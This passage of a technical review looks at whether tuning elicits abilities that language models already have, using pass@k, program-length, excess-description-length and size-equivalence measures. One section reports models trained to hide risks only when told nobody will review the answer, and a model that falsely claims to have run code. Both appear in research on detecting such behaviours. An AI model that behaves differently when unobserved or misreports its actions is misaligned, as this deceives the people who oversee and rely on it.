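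Most of the untuned models produced a correct answer to more than 90% of school maths problems when they were given varied attempts and their answers were read leniently, so tuning did not have to teach them this kind of maths. The results do not show that tuning made the models worse at it.

### The many-attempts test

Researchers also use pass@k deliberately, to look for ability that a single attempt would miss. The usual method is to collect n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

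pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers of which 2 are correct, and k = 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is about 53 percent. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

A model can score higher than another when each gets one attempt per problem, but lower when each gets many and a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time, while its tuned version solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B. With one attempt, the tuned model averages 45 percent and the base model 11 percent. With 16 attempts, the base model leads by 62 percent to 50, and with 256 it scores over 99 percent while the tuned model remains at 50.

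Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and an algorithm makes the reasoning behind correct answers more probable, so nobody has to write example solutions. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions did much better with one attempt per problem, but the models they started from caught up and usually passed them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

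The scores for Qwen2.5-7B show the effect of training for longer.

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than doubled the single-attempt scores, but it slowly reduced the share of problems the model could solve at all. The crossover was less uniform than the paper's text suggests. With all six training algorithms that the researchers compared, the trained model was slightly ahead of its base on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and with three of them it did at least as well as the base on the Omni-MATH test problems.

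Given enough attempts at the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the school competition, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19. The base model solved those 19 and four more. For two AIME problems, the researchers also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. They were about as probable as the base model's own most likely solutions. Training had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already write, which is a strong form of elicitation.

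### Lucky guesses

One objection to giving a model many attempts is that it can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64 percent of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and practically all of them in 8,192.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was just guessing correct answers. On GSM8K, they read its reasoning for the 25 hardest problems it solved and found at least one valid solution for 24. For AIME, they first removed the problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18. Of the hardest ones that the base model then solved, five out of six had a valid solution, and a seventh was too unclear to judge. The base models also caught up on programming problems, which is better evidence because a program that passes a set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

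The hand checks may have been generous. In one AIME solution that the paper prints as correct, the model had to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. It chose a sound method, but it added the ownership figures to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer of 73 is right. A reader could fairly credit the model with knowing the method, but it is less clear that the model could carry it out.

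### Longer training and problems the base model never solved

Another reply is that most RLVR runs are too short and too narrow to teach anything new. Nvidia's ProRL recipe uses much longer training on a wider mix of tasks, and its developers argue that it extends a model's reasoning in areas where the starting model was weak.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models in *The Invisible Leash*, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never did, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised single-attempt success from 12 to 96 percent, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every problem. On three other tasks, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of attempts, so longer training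 does sometimes let a model solve new problems.

The tuned models' losses need careful interpretation. Wu and colleagues report that the starting model solved 93.3 percent of AIME 2024 problems with 8,192 attempts at each, while the tuned model solved 83.3 percent, a difference of three problems. That many random guesses would score nearly 100 percent, so a model whose wrong answers vary more has an advantage unrelated to reasoning. The starting model was also not a true base model, since it had already been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

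Training might also combine skills that the base model has separately. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It completes all five about once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never include a success. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem 59 percent of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, because the base model could sometimes do each step but could not, in practice, solve the whole problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a rough consensus that training sharpens what a model can already do and may bring out new behaviour on tasks just beyond its reach.

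### The dispute in 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the falling pass@k scores reflect how people run the training more than what it can teach. A typical run makes eight attempts at each training problem. If only one is right, the model's estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, so its estimated chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can still make the model's solutions less varied. In their runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, going from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised the average single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 percent but lowered the score at 256 attempts from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

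Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. With no correct answers to reinforce, this training could only make the common wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for everything else. After ordinary training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

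These gains show that the model got better at finding solutions, but 256 failed attempts don't prove that it lacked the ability before. A model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 43 percent of the time. A refined version of the method that Chen and colleagues developed raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, which is three more problems out of 30. On the two benchmarks where ordinary training did the most damage, the refined version only matched the base model.

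Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found that tuning can hide an ability by making a model less likely to begin solutions it can still complete. They used a puzzle called Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. Because a computer can list every solution, they could see which ones a model stopped finding. Between steps 50 and 275 of training, the share of solutions that a 3-billion-parameter model found in 320 attempts fell from 34 to 11 percent. Yet when the researchers supplied the first number and operation of a neglected solution, the model completed a valid solution of that type 21 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when it started on its own.

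Extra attempts reduce the unfairness of a strict answer format to a base model, but the same experiment shows that they don't remove it. Fewer than 3 percent of the untuned model's outputs were in a valid format. At 256 attempts it scored 22.8 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for the model after 50 training steps and 38.5 percent for the fully trained model. A large part of the gain in the first 50 steps probably came from learning to write an answer that the program could read.

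Recent papers still disagree about whether RLVR can take a model beyond its base. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes which outputs a model is likely to produce but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic mistakes largely unchanged. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a well-ordered series of problems can take a model beyond its base. For small models on standard maths problems, there is strong evidence that RLVR mainly makes existing successes more reliable. The evidence that reinforcement learning can never do more is much weaker, since a better choice of training problems has already reversed some of the losses.

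### What many attempts can show about instruction tuning

These results do not directly apply to FLAN, T0 or InstructGPT's supervised stage, which trained on written answers. Written answers can contain things that the base model would never have produced, and this affects pass@k. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same set of maths problems in two ways. Supervised tuning kept or increased the number of problems solved in 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 40.8 percent with one attempt and supervised tuning scored 36.0, but with 256 attempts supervised tuning scored 66.9 percent and reinforcement learning 55.2.

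Supervised tuning can therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve, at least when the answers contain long, worked-out reasoning. The many-attempts test can't show whether FLAN's one-word labels and short answers did anything similar. NLI has three possible answers, so a model that guesses at random gets 98 percent of the questions right at least once in ten attempts. For tasks like these, giving both models the same further training and a single attempt is more informative. The many-attempts test is also hard to apply to InstructGPT's requests, because no program can check whether a story is good.

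Even where guessing is hard, the number of attempts must be kept reasonable for a correct answer to show that the model knew it. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any text. Even a program that chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, without knowing the answer.

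Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. In a pass@k test the answer key does this, and picking one answer out of 256 takes up to 8 bits of information (log₂ 256). Eight bits are very little help with a proof or a long program, where the model still has to produce almost all of the content, but a single bit is enough to answer a yes/no question.

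## Measuring how much information tuning adds

Researchers have also tried to measure, in bits, how much information tuning adds to a model. If a base model needs only a few hundred bytes to reach a high score, most of the ability must already have been in its weights, but if it needs gigabytes, tuning may have supplied much of it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task as the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it:

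C(T, δ) = min { length of P : score of P on task T ≥ δ }

Here P is a program and δ is its score. For school maths, the program receives a question, such as how many fruits there are if you have three apples and two oranges, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. A program that did this from scratch would have to handle English as well as arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long.

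A second definition lets the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that score. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks need a long program without pretrained weights but only a short one with them. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit on the shortest program's length.

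### Programs made from examples, weights and prompts

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs in three ways. Some contain training examples and train the model on them before answering the test questions. Others contain changes to the model's weights. Most of these use LoRA, which leaves the model's large weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two much smaller trained matrices. The rest contain a prompt with solved examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. Each program is a Python script with a data file, and the standard software libraries count as part of the computer.

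The examples and prompts take up less space than their text would suggest, because the program uses the model itself to decompress them. A token then costs

−log₂ p(token | the text before it)

bits. If the model gives a token a probability of 1/2, storing it takes 1 bit, and at a probability of 1/64 it takes 6. A solved maths problem is therefore cheap to store for a model that could almost have written the solution itself.

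The tests used SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. Given only the questions, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 percent. The scripts alone take at least 2,080 bits, so at most about 285 bytes of that program can be examples or prompt text.

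The score of 72 percent is strong evidence of latent ability, because 285 bytes is too little to teach a model arithmetic, and guessing numbers in the right format would not score that high. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4.

Further gains required much more information. Bringing the largest model to 78.4 percent on GSM8K took about 150 kilobytes, and even the longest programs did little better. Prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and weight changes at the longest.

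### What pretraining and post-training contribute

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied their methods to models with random weights. The best GSM8K score they could reach with Olmo3-7B was 1.1 percent from random weights and 67.6 percent from pretrained ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules that a program can check, the best scores were 26.6 and 68.5 percent. The 26.6 percent from random weights probably reflects easy rules, such as avoiding commas, that even nonsense can satisfy.

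Pretraining was clearly necessary for the maths score, because training on up to 395,000 maths examples achieved almost nothing without it. The pretrained model may still have learned from the examples, just as a reader may learn a great deal from a textbook that is useless to someone who can't read.

The cost of the best scores is harder to interpret. For the pretrained Olmo3-7B, reaching its best score took about 625 kilobytes on GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes on IFEval. SmolLM3 needed 6.2 gigabytes on GSM8K, but that figure greatly overstates the information involved. It is about the size of a complete copy of the model, with 16 bits for each weight:

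(3 × 10⁹) × 16 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁰ bits.

The compressed training data take up about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training could in principle produce the same weights, and it would be more than a thousand times shorter than the weights themselves.

Models that had also been through post-training, the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, needed far shorter programs. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved their scores. SmolLM3's best score also rose with post-training, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval.

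However, the post-training data of both model families included material based on GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect. SmolLM3 was also trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between its first stage, which they treat as pretraining, and its post-training. Some of its gain may have come from that extra training.

Post-training may have added a lot to a model even if the program for the post-trained model is short, because the program can use the model's weights without counting them toward its length. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion distinct tokens, and whatever the model learned from them is now in those weights.

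### Training a handful of parameters

Another way to limit the information in tuning is to train very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures the result as the share of the full improvement that remains:

gap recovered = (score after limited tuning − score before) / (score after full tuning − score before)

If a model scores 20 percent before tuning and 80 percent after full tuning, a partly tuned version that scores 50 percent has recovered half of the gap. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent of it. The share recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across several model families and kinds of task. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, and 10,000 hold at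 most 20 kilobytes.

A model can recover half of a gap without gaining half of the ability. In Kung and Peng's experiment, tuning on one example per task recovered 77 percent of the gap that 200 examples closed, although the model was still only guessing among the permitted answers. The last few points of a gap may therefore be better evidence of ability than the first half.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained even fewer. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

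W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W, the P matrices are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the few numbers in v, which many layers can share. Training 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent.

Some of that gain probably came from learning the answer format. In another of the paper's evaluations, the same model scores 88.2 percent before this training and 91.8 percent with 13 trained parameters. Harder tests give better evidence. The average over six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 parameters, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show how little tuning a base model needs.

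With 13 parameters, supervised tuning on written solutions did much worse, reaching only 83 percent on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that it makes the model absorb the wording of each solution as well as the useful part. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most 1 bit. Four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, repeated three times, provide at most 90,000 bits, and the 13 parameters can hold 208 bits. If Morris and colleagues are right, supervised tuning may need a large update even when the model already has the ability to solve the problems.

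Tiny updates work better on some models than on others. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that training a few parameters kept much of the improvement on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, ordinary LoRA raised GSM8K scores by about 19 points, but apparently none of TinyLoRA's few random directions was useful. A model can therefore fail this test even if a small update in a different direction would work.

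A stricter test removes all information about right answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains models with random rewards and proves that these carry no information about correctness, as long as researchers don't use correct answers to guide the training in other ways. If a model still improves, the rewards can't have taught it what is correct. If it doesn't improve, the result is less informative, since more training might have worked.

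### Excess description length

The number of trained parameters sets only a ceiling on the information in an update, because a 16-bit parameter can hold much less than 16 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues, instead measures how much reusable information the model takes from its training data:

EDL = [ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ ] − n × L

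Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the i-th answer using the model's predictions just before it trains on that answer. L is the average number of bits the final model needs to encode an answer to a new question.

Suppose Alice has a set of questions and answers, while Bob has only the questions. Both have the same base model. Alice sends the answers one at a time, encoded with the model's current predictions, and after each answer they both train their copies on it. The sum in brackets is the total length of her messages. Some of those bits describe particular answers and don't help predict any others, so the formula subtracts the number of bits it would take to encode the same number of new answers with the final model.

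If the answers are coin flips, for example, sending 1,000 of them takes 1,000 bits. The final model may have memorised every flip, but it learned nothing that helps predict new ones. It still needs 1 bit for each new flip, so the EDL is zero.

Suppose a base model can already carry out eight different tasks but has no information about which one the questions require. Each task would give a different answer to the first question, so that answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode and identifies the task. Later answers take no more bits, so the EDL stays at 3 bits however many examples follow.

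Compare this with a model that must learn 100 unrelated facts from examples that each contain one fact chosen at random. An answer costs 3 bits the first time its fact appears and nothing after that. For this case, Donoway and colleagues derive

EDL ≈ KΔ [ 1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K) ]

where K is the number of facts, Δ the cost of a new one and n the number of examples. With K = 100 and Δ = 3, the two cases compare as follows.

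| Training examples | Choosing a known task: total bits | Bits per example | Learning 100 facts: total bits | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 79 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.015 | 178 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 300 | 0.30 |

The bits per example fall from the start when tuning elicits an ability, but rise at first when it teaches one, because the model has to cover much of the material before it does well on new questions. The total alone can mislead, since after 10 examples the model learning facts has the lower EDL only because it has learned so little.

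*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to real models and reports that elicitation and teaching produce distinct patterns in EDL. Elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach much of a model's best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and instruction following.

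The most convincing evidence comes from changing what a model knows beforehand. In companion experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, researchers first taught a model multiplication in one notation. A later multiplication task then looked like elicitation, and the information it needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the model to multiply, they knew it already had the ability.

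A small adapter could absorb about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, and more than 1 bit in teaching, before it fell behind full tuning. The paper offers no theoretical explanation for these values.

Format can distort the measure, as it distorts test scores. If a base model usually continues a question with more questions, it might give the answer "yes" a probability of 1/100. Encoding that answer then takes 6.6 bits, most of which may only specify the one-word format. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

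Donoway and colleagues also argue that one yes/no answer can provide many bits about which rule applies, but this is true only when the answer is surprising. If a model's probabilities are accurate, such answers are rare enough that a yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit on average. EDL also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, and they have so far worked it out only for supervised tuning.

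### A check on behaviours known to be present

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to look for behaviours that a model shows only in unusual circumstances. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave, for instance by leaving out obvious risks, only when the prompt stated that nobody would review the answer. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt did not distinguish these models from controls without the hidden behaviour.

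Tuning distinguished the models with a hidden behaviour from their controls. Kane and colleagues trained 5 percent of each model's parameters on open examples of the behaviour, without the trigger. In every case, the model with the hidden behaviour then showed it more strongly than its control.

The same approach worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately put into the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says that it has run code when it hasn't. Training 5 percent of the adapter's parameters produced 64 percent of the score for this behaviour that training the whole adapter did. For two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

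Training too few parameters taught the models nothing, and training every parameter removed the difference. No single number of parameters separates latent behaviours from absent ones, so researchers have to find the right range by comparing against a model or behaviour whose status is known. All of these models could already produce the behaviours, so the experiments concern how readily a model does something, which is closer to the question about instruction following than to the one about reasoning.

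### A short program can still add something essential

The length of a program doesn't measure how important its contents are. A cipher key is essential for decoding a message, yet it contains far less information than a long list of telephone numbers, which would give the model no new skill. The case for elicitation on GSM8K also depends on what the program contains, because 285 bytes of examples or prompt text could not explain both English and arithmetic to a model that knew neither.

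A deeper problem is that program length doesn't account for computing time. A short script could generate millions of random multiplication problems, calculate the answers in Python and train a model on them for a month. The model might learn a skill it had completely lacked, yet the program would fit in a kilobyte. Because the script can calculate the answers without the model, the weights would contain almost no information about the task by the definition above. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues could estimate only the program length with the weights, and a short length alone doesn't show whether the model already had the skill or learned it from the script.

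EDL handles this case better because it counts every answer to which the model assigned a low probability, including answers that a script generated. The programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested didn't generate problems in this way, so the objection barely weakens their results.

One can also accept that an ability was latent and still object to calling the tuning superficial. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes reinforcement learning as strengthening behaviours already latent from pretraining, and notes that a few thousand training prompts can raise maths scores more than millions of written samples. Even if it takes few bits, a change that makes occasional success reliable may matter a great deal to anyone using the model.

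### Is a better maths score superficial?

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define "superficial" by where in the model a change occurs. A language model processes text through many layers, then a final matrix converts the result into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues retrained only the final matrix, so the model could change how it chose tokens but not how it processed the text. They trained the matrix to match the next-token probabilities of the official tuned version, Llama-2-chat.

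| Model | GSM8K, 7B (%) | GSM8K, 13B (%) | TruthfulQA, 7B (%) | TruthfulQA, 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama-2 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| Base with retrained output matrix | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Llama-2-chat | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

Retraining the output matrix produced more than half of the gain on GSM8K and between two-thirds and nearly all of the gain on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. It also removed all the toxic and unsafe answers in two safety tests, as full tuning did. Chen and colleagues concluded that most of alignment's effect is superficial, but that reasoning also depends on deeper changes.

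One of their examples shows both parts. A customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output matrix, the model worked step by step and correctly found costs of $204, $160 and $330, but gave their total as $894. Llama-2-chat gave the correct total of $694.

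Changing the choice of words was thus enough to make the base model multiply each price by the right quantity, which supports elicitation. Its mistake in the last step is weaker evidence that tuning taught Llama-2-chat to add, because the base model might have produced the right total on another attempt or after a small change to an earlier layer.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit superficial changes to the output matrix. When they tried the method on Olmo3-7B, it produced neither short programs nor high scores. The matrix is also large. In Llama-2-7B it has 32,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million numbers. TinyLoRA changed only 13 numbers, but they affected how the model processed text throughout its layers. That change is deep by Chen and colleagues' definition, even though it is tiny when measured by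 program length.

The two definitions therefore measure different things. Chen and colleagues show that a new choice of words does not account for all of the gain in reasoning, but the rest was not necessarily new to the model, because an ability can be latent in the earlier layers and still need a change there to bring it out.

### What the measures imply for FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT

None of these studies measured FLAN, T0 or InstructGPT, but some of the original experiments allow rough estimates. The best one comes from prompt tuning on LaMDA-PT, FLAN's base model. With ten trained vectors, LaMDA-PT beat zero-shot FLAN's average scores on RTE and CB, two natural language inference tests. The vectors contain about 82,000 numbers, which take up 1.3 million bits, or 164 kilobytes, at 16 bits each.

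The information about which answers were correct was smaller still. CB has 250 training examples with three possible labels, so Alice could send Bob all the labels in

250 × log₂ 3 ≈ 396 bits,

or about 50 bytes, if the model started out no worse than guessing. So little information could hardly have taught LaMDA-PT to compare sentences. This strengthens the case that FLAN's gains in NLI came largely from elicitation, although CB is a very small test and FLAN, unlike the prompt-tuned model, never trained on NLI.

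Results on WiC, the word-sense test, suggest the opposite. With the same 164 kilobytes, LaMDA-PT still scored close to chance, while prompt-tuned FLAN did much better. But the TinyLoRA results on Llama and Mistral show that one kind of small update can fail where another would have worked.

Counting bits improves on OpenAI's compute-based argument about InstructGPT. The raters' written answers total about 620,000 tokens. Assuming an average of 2 bits per token under GPT-3's predictions, they would contain about 155 kilobytes of information. A ranking of nine outputs without ties contains log₂ 9! ≈ 18.5 bits, so the 33,207 rankings used to train the reward model add at most 77 kilobytes.

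At the same 2 bits per token, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of pretraining text hold about 75 gigabytes of information. The raters therefore supplied about three millionths as much information as the pretraining text, while InstructGPT's tuning used 1.6 percent as much compute as pretraining. Two hundred kilobytes could still contain something important, but it is very little for learning how to write stories, summaries and advertisements. For the smallest InstructGPT, the 200 kilobytes don't include whatever the 6-billion-parameter reward model passed on from its own pretraining.

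No such estimate settles the question for T0, which trained on at least 13 billion tokens of labelled tasks. T0 is the easiest of the three to test, because its weights and those of its base model, T5+LM, are public, while those of LaMDA-PT and GPT-3 are not. Researchers could tune T5+LM on growing numbers of NLI examples and see whether the number of bits it learns per example falls from the start or rises first. They could also look for the smallest update that raises its RTE score to T0's 81.2 percent. If a few hundred bytes were enough, T5+LM's near-chance score would mostly reflect a failure to use what it had learned in pretraining.

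## How much model size tuning is worth

The effect of tuning can also be measured by how large a base model would have to be to match the tuned one. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Their raters' preferences support this, but on their tests, tuning was equivalent to anything from no increase in size to a nearly fiftyfold one, depending on the test and on whether the prompt contained solved examples.

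### Converting a score into a size

The scores that Ouyang and colleagues published for InstructGPT include untuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Suppose that between two of these sizes the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of size. The base model that would match a tuned model's score s then has size N, where

log N = log N₁ + (s − s₁)/(s₂ − s₁) × (log N₂ − log N₁)

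and N₁ and N₂ are the base models scoring just below and just above s, with scores s₁ and s₂.

On SST, the film review test, the smallest InstructGPT scored 81.2 percent with no examples in the prompt. The 6-billion-parameter base model scored 61.6 percent and the full GPT-3 scored 89.8, so the tuned model's score is about 70 percent of the way from the smaller base model's to the larger one's. The full GPT-3 is 29 times larger than the 6-billion-parameter model, and 29 to the power of 0.7 is a little over 10. A base model with the same score as the tuned model would therefore have about 63 billion parameters, 48 times as many.

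On HellaSwag, the tuned model scored 55.2, its own base model 54.9, and the 6-billion-parameter base model 67.3. A base model that matches the tuned model's score has 1.35 billion parameters, so tuning was worth a 1.04-fold increase in model size.

The table gives the result for all eight tests. In the last two columns, the tuned and untuned models both get solved examples.

| Test | Matching base model, no examples | Gain | Matching base model, with examples | Gain |
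|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | 63 billion | 48 | under 1.3 billion | below 1 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 37 billion | 29 | 4.8 billion | 3.7 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 2.7 billion | 2.1 | 3.2 billion | 2.5 |
| RTE (NLI) | 1.6 billion | 1.2 | under 1.3 billion | below 1 |
| HellaSwag (best ending) | 1.35 billion | 1.04 | 1.45 billion | 1.1 |
| SQuADv2, DROP, French to English | under 1.3 billion | below 1 | under 1.3 billion | below 1 |

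The figure of 48 is very rough. The base score on SST barely changes between 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, then rises 28 points by 175 billion, and the rise could happen anywhere in that range. Without the straight-line assumption, we can only say that the gain is between 5 and 135. The WSC figures are even less reliable because the test is so small.

The gain on SST disappears when the base model gets examples too. With 15 solved reviews in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter base model scored 84.2 percent. A base model would need 90 billion parameters to reach that score zero-shot, so by this measure the 15 reviews are worth a 69-fold increase in size, more than all of InstructGPT's training. Fifteen reviews can't give a model everything it would gain from 89 billion extra parameters. The conversion gives such a large number because small base models do so badly on SST without examples.

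The model trained only through the supervised stage is a partial exception, because it keeps some of its advantage on SST when both models are given examples. Its zero-shot score of 87.3 is worth a hundredfold increase in size, and its score of 90.9 with examples is still worth a threefold increase.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the same kind of conversion for a range of techniques that improve a model after pretraining, including prompts, tools and tuning. They used training compute instead of size:

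compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to pretrain the improved model, and C′ is the compute needed to pretrain an equally good model without the improvement. If a tuned model matches an untuned one that took five times as much compute to pretrain, the gain is 5. Ideally, both models come from the same family and use their compute as efficiently as possible. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they usually estimated a lower bound from a published case in which a small improved model beat a larger one without the improvement.

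Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and many were above 20, while the tuning they required typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues report a gain of over 3,900 on raters' preferences, over 130 on three standard tests, and none on many others.

The figure of 3,900 comes from multiplying 30 by 130. The supervised stage raised the model's win rate by more than a 30-fold increase in size did, and reinforcement learning then raised it by more than a 130-fold increase did. In a footnote, the same paper uses 4 instead of 30, which gives 520. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined techniques usually yield less than the product of their separate gains. They also call the preference measure overly optimistic, because reinforcement learning trained the model to do well on it. They note that OpenAI's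 few-shot prefix, which required no training, improved GPT-3's ratings by more than a 130-fold increase in size did.

The three tests with a gain over 130 are TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests. On all three, the smallest InstructGPT beat the full GPT-3, but the untuned models barely improve with size. Their summaries of news articles score 18.2, 19.7 and 19.6 from smallest to largest, so it is unclear whether any amount of extra pretraining would have matched the tuned model's 21.4. Ouyang and colleagues' results table also has identical figures for the two summarisation tests across all 12 models, probably because of a copying error, so it may contain real results for only two of the three tests.

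The ratio can be misleading on TruthfulQA. With the standard prompt, the untuned 1.3-billion-parameter model gave true answers 31.2 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for the full GPT-3. The rule for lower bounds would therefore give the small model a gain of more than 130-fold even without tuning. The order is more sensible when only answers that are both true and informative count, with 19.3 percent for the small base model, 25.1 percent for the full GPT-3 and 28.5 percent for the small tuned model.

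Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain can mean that extra pretraining does little for the test, rather than that the technique does a lot. Extending a trend line makes this problem worse. Their fitted line gave a gain of 1.2 million on competition maths for Minerva, a model tuned on scientific text that also took a majority vote over many answers. They describe some of these estimates as implausibly high.

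On SuperGLUE, few-shot prompting was worth more than a 26-fold increase in model size, because a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 given just one example beat the full 175-billion-parameter model given none. On two other tests, it was worth about a twofold increase. A prompt can therefore provide, without any training, much of the benefit that seems to come from tuning.

### The same training for every model

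A fairer comparison gives every model the same preparation before the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know why recent base models score so much higher than older ones trained with as much compute.

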